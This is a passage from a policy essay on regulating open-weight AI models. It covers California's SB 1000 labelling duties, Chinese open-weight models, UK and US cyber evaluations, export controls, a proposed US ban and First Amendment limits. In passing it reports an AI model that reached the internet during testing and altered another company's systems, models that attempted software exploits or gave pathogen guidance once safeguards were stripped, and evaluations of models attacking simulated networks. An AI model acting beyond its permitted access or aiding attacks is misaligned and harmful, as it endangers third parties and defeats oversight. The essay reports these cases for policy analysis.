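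### What became law

WITNESS wanted the legislature to keep the revocation rule, writing in August that terminating the licence is the only tool available once a licensee has removed the labels. The final law, Senate Bill 1000, is milder. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it took effect immediately.

Once a developer knows that an identifiable licensee has altered a system so that it no longer complies, the enacted text (CalMatters, 2026) gives the developer 72 hours to end the licensee's authorisation or send a warning. A warned licensee has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, and must report which it did. If the licensee does neither, or doesn't reply, the developer must report it to California's attorney general. A developer with an irrevocable licence can therefore comply without revoking the licence, which answers the coalition's main objection.

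The limits from the June draft remain. Suppose a journalist tells a developer that a named company has stripped the labels from its image model and is selling the results. The developer has to act, and the attorney general may learn which company to pursue. If the developer instead finds the same altered model under an invented username, it may have no identifiable licensee to warn. The Act doesn't define "identifiable", so a court would have to decide whether an account with a working email address is enough. Developers have no duty to look for misuse, so those that investigate it take on more obligations than the rest.

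The rule therefore excludes anonymous users almost by design. The original duty also depended on what the developer knew, so the 2026 amendments are only part of the cause.

The new law is also broader because it removes the million-user threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). It now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public in California can use, which probably includes many people who modify models and publish their own versions. A hobbyist who uploads an image model under a false name may therefore have a legal duty to label its output, with a penalty of $5,000 for each day of violation, and still be impossible to fine.

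### Download sites

The rule for download sites avoids this problem because a site can remove a model without knowing who uploaded it. From 1 January 2027, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) prohibits sites that offer model weights or source code for download from knowingly making available a system that fails to place the required labels. Senate Bill 1000 left this duty unchanged but removed the user threshold, which greatly increased the number of models the duty could affect. The thousands of small image-model variants on Civitai are the obvious candidates.

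Much depends on "knowingly", which the Act doesn't define. A site that receives a detailed complaint about a particular model and leaves it up would find it hard to argue that it didn't know. Knowing only that many image models lack labels is probably not enough. A download site can't rely on the sentence that frees developers from monitoring, because that sentence applies only to developers' dealings with their licensees. However, the knowledge requirement may protect the site in much the same way.

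A download site may also be unable to tell from the weights alone whether a system complies, because the software that runs the model often adds the label. The same file can therefore produce labelled images in one program and unlabelled images in another.

This uncertainty encourages sites to remove too much. Suppose a site's lawyers think there is a 1 percent chance that a court would penalise it for keeping a model. At $5,000 per violation, the expected penalty is $50, which is more than the site is likely to earn from a free model with a few dozen downloads. Removing the model costs the site nothing, even if the model was lawful. The Act limits the penalty somewhat, because download sites are not on the list of businesses for which each day counts as a new violation.

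A site could instead ask uploaders to confirm that their models place labels. That would cost little and avoid removing many lawful models, but dishonest uploaders would give false confirmations. Removing an unlabelled model will make it harder to find, but won't affect existing copies or sites that ignore California's law.

### Knowledge and control

Slater (2026) argues in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that legal duties should reflect what each party knows and controls. He objects to laws that assume one company makes a product, distributes it and can control what happens afterwards. His example is a California law that required operating systems to ask users their age during account setup. Apple and Microsoft can do this, but volunteers maintain some versions of Linux, which may have no central accounts. The legislature exempted operating systems that people may freely copy, change and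 share, but kept the duty on companies able to carry it out.

For open-weight models, the principle counts against making developers police people they don't know. It supports testing before release much more strongly, because at that stage only the developer has the model and it knows more about the model than anyone else. The EU's duties for systemic-risk models fit the principle fairly well.

A developer of open-weight models, however, gives up control by choice. Arguably, a company that knows it won't be able to correct a mistake should have to take more care beforehand, and shouldn't escape responsibility because it has made itself powerless. Slater would presumably reply that lasting permission is what makes open software useful, so a law that punished developers for granting it would destroy the benefit. That is a good reason not to require developers to revoke that permission, but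 a legislature would still have to decide how dangerous a model has to be before its developer should keep the weights private.

Sometimes a business outside the AI industry has the knowledge and control that a developer lacks. On the same day that he signed Senate Bill 1000, Governor Newsom signed another law that requires companies that make genetic material to verify their customers and check what they send out (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026).

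## When the developer is abroad: the 2026 US dispute over Chinese open-weight models

Under the enforcement-gap argument, the legal duty moves from deployers to the developer because the developer is an identifiable company. But the developers of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 are usually based in China, where US regulators have little power to bind them.

### Who makes the strongest open models

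A few years ago, claims that open models were catching up with closed ones were usually about Meta's Llama. According to *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026), every open model that drew such attention in the 12 months to February 2026 came from China. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.AI released in June, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

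Z.AI is not anonymous. CAISI notes that the company listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, earned $105 million in revenue in 2025 and had a market value of about $65 billion by mid-July. By Shavell's reasoning, a company with that much to lose should be easy to deter, but an American court can collect only from assets within its reach, and a developer can publish weights without holding assets in the United States.

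The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten for the open models it tested in 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). AISI based this estimate on two tests. The first gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. The second had models attack a simulated company network. The full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

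AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind, and the simulated network had no defenders. It also made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The estimate does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the gap on its page *Open-weight models*, put the cyber lag at six to seven months in October. It uses a different index, so its figure does not necessarily mean the gap has widened since July.

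Moonshot, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested it before then and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. When the testers asked it to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying, but it never gained full control of the target. The best models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

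Two governments tested a foreign open-weight model before its developer was due to publish the weights, which is roughly what the enforcement-gap argument supports. They could do this because Moonshot hosted the model first. If the results had been alarming, the institutes could have warned people, but they could not have stopped the release on the basis of a test result alone.

### Controls on weights and on access

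The United States has twice applied export controls to AI models themselves. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence to send certain model weights to any other country. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the control covered closed models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Another law firm's summary, King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, confirms that the control did not cover open-weight models.

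A licence requirement can stop a developer from sending a secret file abroad, but it can't stop people abroad from downloading a public one. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* gives this as the reason the licensing requirement covers only weights that companies keep private, and not open weights. BIS does not currently enforce the requirement.

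On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer worldwide.

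The legal basis for the controls was doubtful. An essay in the Harvard Law Review discusses whether a provider has "exported" anything when a foreigner types a prompt and receives a reply, since the weights never move. One customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its authority, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Nearly three weeks after the letter, the government lifted the controls in return for additional safeguards. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, sees the reversal as a sign that such a restriction is hard to sustain while comparable models are available elsewhere.

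Still, the directive quickly cut off access because Anthropic ran the models and could turn them off. The developer of a published model could not have shut off copies that others had already downloaded. Export controls are also poorly suited to Chinese weights, because American users import them. To keep them out, the government would have to restrict American companies that download or host them.

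### The proposed ban

In July 2026, reports suggested that some US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Part of the motive was distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said his agency saw Chinese distillation of American models as a form of intellectual-property theft. According to the legal site Lawfare, others suggested making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that sanctions were "on the table".

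Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with an open letter against broad restrictions on open models. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* notes that Anthropic and Amazon did not sign. Some critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a statement the company published in late July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He worried that an authoritarian government might build more powerful AI than the United States has, but he considered a ban on open weights irrelevant to that risk, because the most dangerous model could be one trained in secret and given only to the Chinese military. He also worried that people might use powerful models for cyberattacks or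 biological attacks. He thought open weights could raise that risk, but that a ban on their use by American businesses would not reduce it, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

This objection to a rule on deployers is based on the enforcement gap. The bank with a call centre would obey the ban and lose a cheap model, but the ban wouldn't stop the saboteur from using it.

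Amodei asked for three other measures. He wanted the United States to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. He also wanted to require all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to pass safety tests before release. He conceded that testing "would need to be global" to be effective, so even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. He thought limited cooperation was possible because an engineered pandemic would threaten China too.

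The concession matters because a pre-release duty in American law binds Anthropic and Meta but not Moonshot. If Moonshot publishes a model of similar ability six months later, the duty has done little more than give people some time to prepare. The EU's duties also cover foreign developers, but the EU would have difficulty enforcing them against a developer with no European business to lose.

Amodei also disputed the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared the reverse in biology, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a vaccination campaign takes years. Evidence on software has also weakened the letter's claim, because publishing a security fix may now show attackers how to exploit the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received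 the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

### Who gains from testing

Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, so they lose customers when companies switch to free Chinese ones. Axios reports that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, see a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but says that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors.

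Amodei replied that a ban would indeed shield American AI companies from competition, and that he opposed it. The tests he wants would also apply to closed models, and would exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. Outside reporting gives his reply some support. According to Axios, Anthropic had endorsed a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent testing every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that failed to comply, while OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. A company that only wanted to burden its rivals would have had little reason to prefer the stricter bill.

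Even so, the same test can affect developers unequally. The developer of a closed model with too much knowledge of viruses can add filters, monitor its customers and perhaps pass. The developer of an open-weight model cannot rely on those measures and may have to keep the weights private. That would help closed-model companies commercially, whatever their motives, but the unequal effect reflects a real difference in risk. The other side has commercial interests too, since Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run downloaded models.

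OpenAI told Axios that progress in Chinese models was "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly. It did not explain how open release would work under such a framework.

### Should open models go through the US review?

The Trump administration has set up a voluntary safety review for AI models that apparently excludes open-weight ones. MacCarthy attributes this partly to a successful campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association against restrictions on open models. He agrees with them that a general ban would be a terrible idea but sees no reason for the exemption. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), he argues that Chinese models should undergo the same mandatory testing as any others.

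His best example involves an American company, Meta. While a contractor was testing Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, a configuration error let the model reach the internet, where it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the exemption, Muse Spark 1.2 would get less scrutiny than 1.1, even though Meta can withdraw a closed model but not published weights.

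Some people think that testing an open model is pointless because users can strip out its safeguards. MacCarthy describes an experiment by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models by fine-tuning or distilling them. This reply is rather weak, since a company that hosts its model has some chance of noticing. A better answer is Seger and colleagues' older proposal that testers strip out the safeguards themselves and evaluate the model without them.

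### Could the government enforce a ban?

MacCarthy wants the government to ban models that fail the test, because a test needs consequences. In June, Amodei had similarly wanted officials to be able to stop or discourage the release of any model that outside testers judged too risky. Rozenshtein, a law professor who quotes this proposal, notes that Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

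If the developer is foreign, the government would have to enforce such a ban further down the chain. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. MacCarthy is fairly confident that a ban could be implemented. He quotes the journalist Tony Peng's objection that published weights spread worldwide within minutes, so a US ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. He replies that governments hear the same objection to gun bans and ban guns anyway, with good results. To get a prohibited model, a person would have to download it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law can reach all of those. A ban would push the model into the same underground market as stolen credit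 cards, and most companies would never use it.

He is right about ordinary use. If Hugging Face and the big cloud companies dropped a model, American start-ups would stop building on it. But that would not remove copies already on somebody's disk or on a site abroad. A user can download the file from a foreign server and run it on their own machine without involving any American business.

The size of the largest models supports MacCarthy's argument, at least for a while. A model with a trillion weights, stored at four bits each, fills 500 gigabytes, about 20 times the memory of the graphics card that is enough to make a celebrity deepfake variant. Most people would have to rent a server to run it at a useful speed. But a cloud company doesn't automatically know which model a customer has loaded, and the customer can rent from a foreign company instead. Epoch AI also found in August 2025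 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models from a year or less earlier. A ban that relies on cloud companies may therefore work against today's largest model but fail a year later against a small one that does the same things.

A ban that some people evade may still be worth having, depending on whom it stops. If 1,000 people would like to use a model for an attack and each has a 0.5 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99 percent (1 − 0.995^1000). If a ban deters 900 of them at random, that chance falls to 39 percent (1 − 0.995^100). But a ban is more likely to deter the casual ones, and if the 100 who remain are skilled enough to have a 4 percent chance each, the chance of at least one success is still 98 percent. MacCarthy's comparison with guns therefore works best where harm rises with the number of users, as it does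 with nudify services, and much less well where a few determined people could do most of the damage.

MacCarthy considers offshore facilities and companies the real obstacle, and his remedy is cooperation with China, which already works with the United States against child-abuse networks and scam centres. He hoped that safety talks due to begin in September 2026 would be a starting point. He also wants the US government to make compliance with its safety rules a condition of access to the American market, which would give Chinese developers a reason to cooperate. The threat of exclusion would give the government some leverage over a company that sells hosted access to its models in the United States, but less over a developer that only gives away weights.

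### Free speech

An order to take down model weights could also conflict with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights, though it probably does protect the algorithms behind them. Yet they conclude that restricting open release would be a prior restraint, a government order blocking publication in advance, which American courts treat with particular suspicion. They reached this conclusion even though they were looking for a legal way to constrain dangerous AI. Requiring a licence before release is the most direct way to act on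 the enforcement-gap argument, but probably also the most vulnerable to legal challenge. A law that required testing but let developers publish whatever the results would be easier to defend, but models that failed the tests could still circulate.

### Chips instead of models

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models after developers lose control of them, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Amodei relies most on the supply of chips. Training a leading model takes large numbers of advanced chips, and Amodei thinks China cannot make enough of its own to overtake the United States. Chips are also physical objects that customs officers can stop. He argues that chip controls also indirectly reduce the risk of misuse by slowing the training of models that are "out of reach of US law".

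Chinese companies could get around the earlier controls by renting time on chips in other countries. BIS closed much of that gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Because buyers might divert chips to China, BIS also added licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excluded qualifying American-owned buyers. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes the result as much closer scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres.

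The duty now falls on businesses that sell chips or run data centres. Many of them need American technology or customers, so US law has more power over them than over Moonshot. However, the rule requires licences instead of cutting off all access. Even a long delay at Moonshot would not necessarily hold back other open models because, according to CAISI, a growing number of Chinese companies are reaching the open-weight frontier.

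Critics doubt that these controls achieve their aims. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls for abandoning export controls that fail while imposing serious costs, and for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely. A more moderate article in Just Security argues that controls can buy time but are unlikely to succeed once people worldwide are sharing and adapting open models. Buying time is still useful, because slower Chinese training would lengthen the lag between closed and open models, which AISI regards as a period in which defenders can prepare.

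None of this affects the use of a model that is already public. Running a model takes so much less computing power than training it that a rule strict enough to keep a Chinese company from training its next model would still leave plenty of chips for running its existing ones. A common estimate for running a language model is two operations per parameter for each token, compared with six for training. The 70-billion-parameter model described earlier took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train. Using it to process 100 million tokens, the limit AISI set for one complete attempt on its simulated network, would take about 1.4 × 10^19, or 450,000 times fewer. AISI estimated that an attempt of that length cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model.
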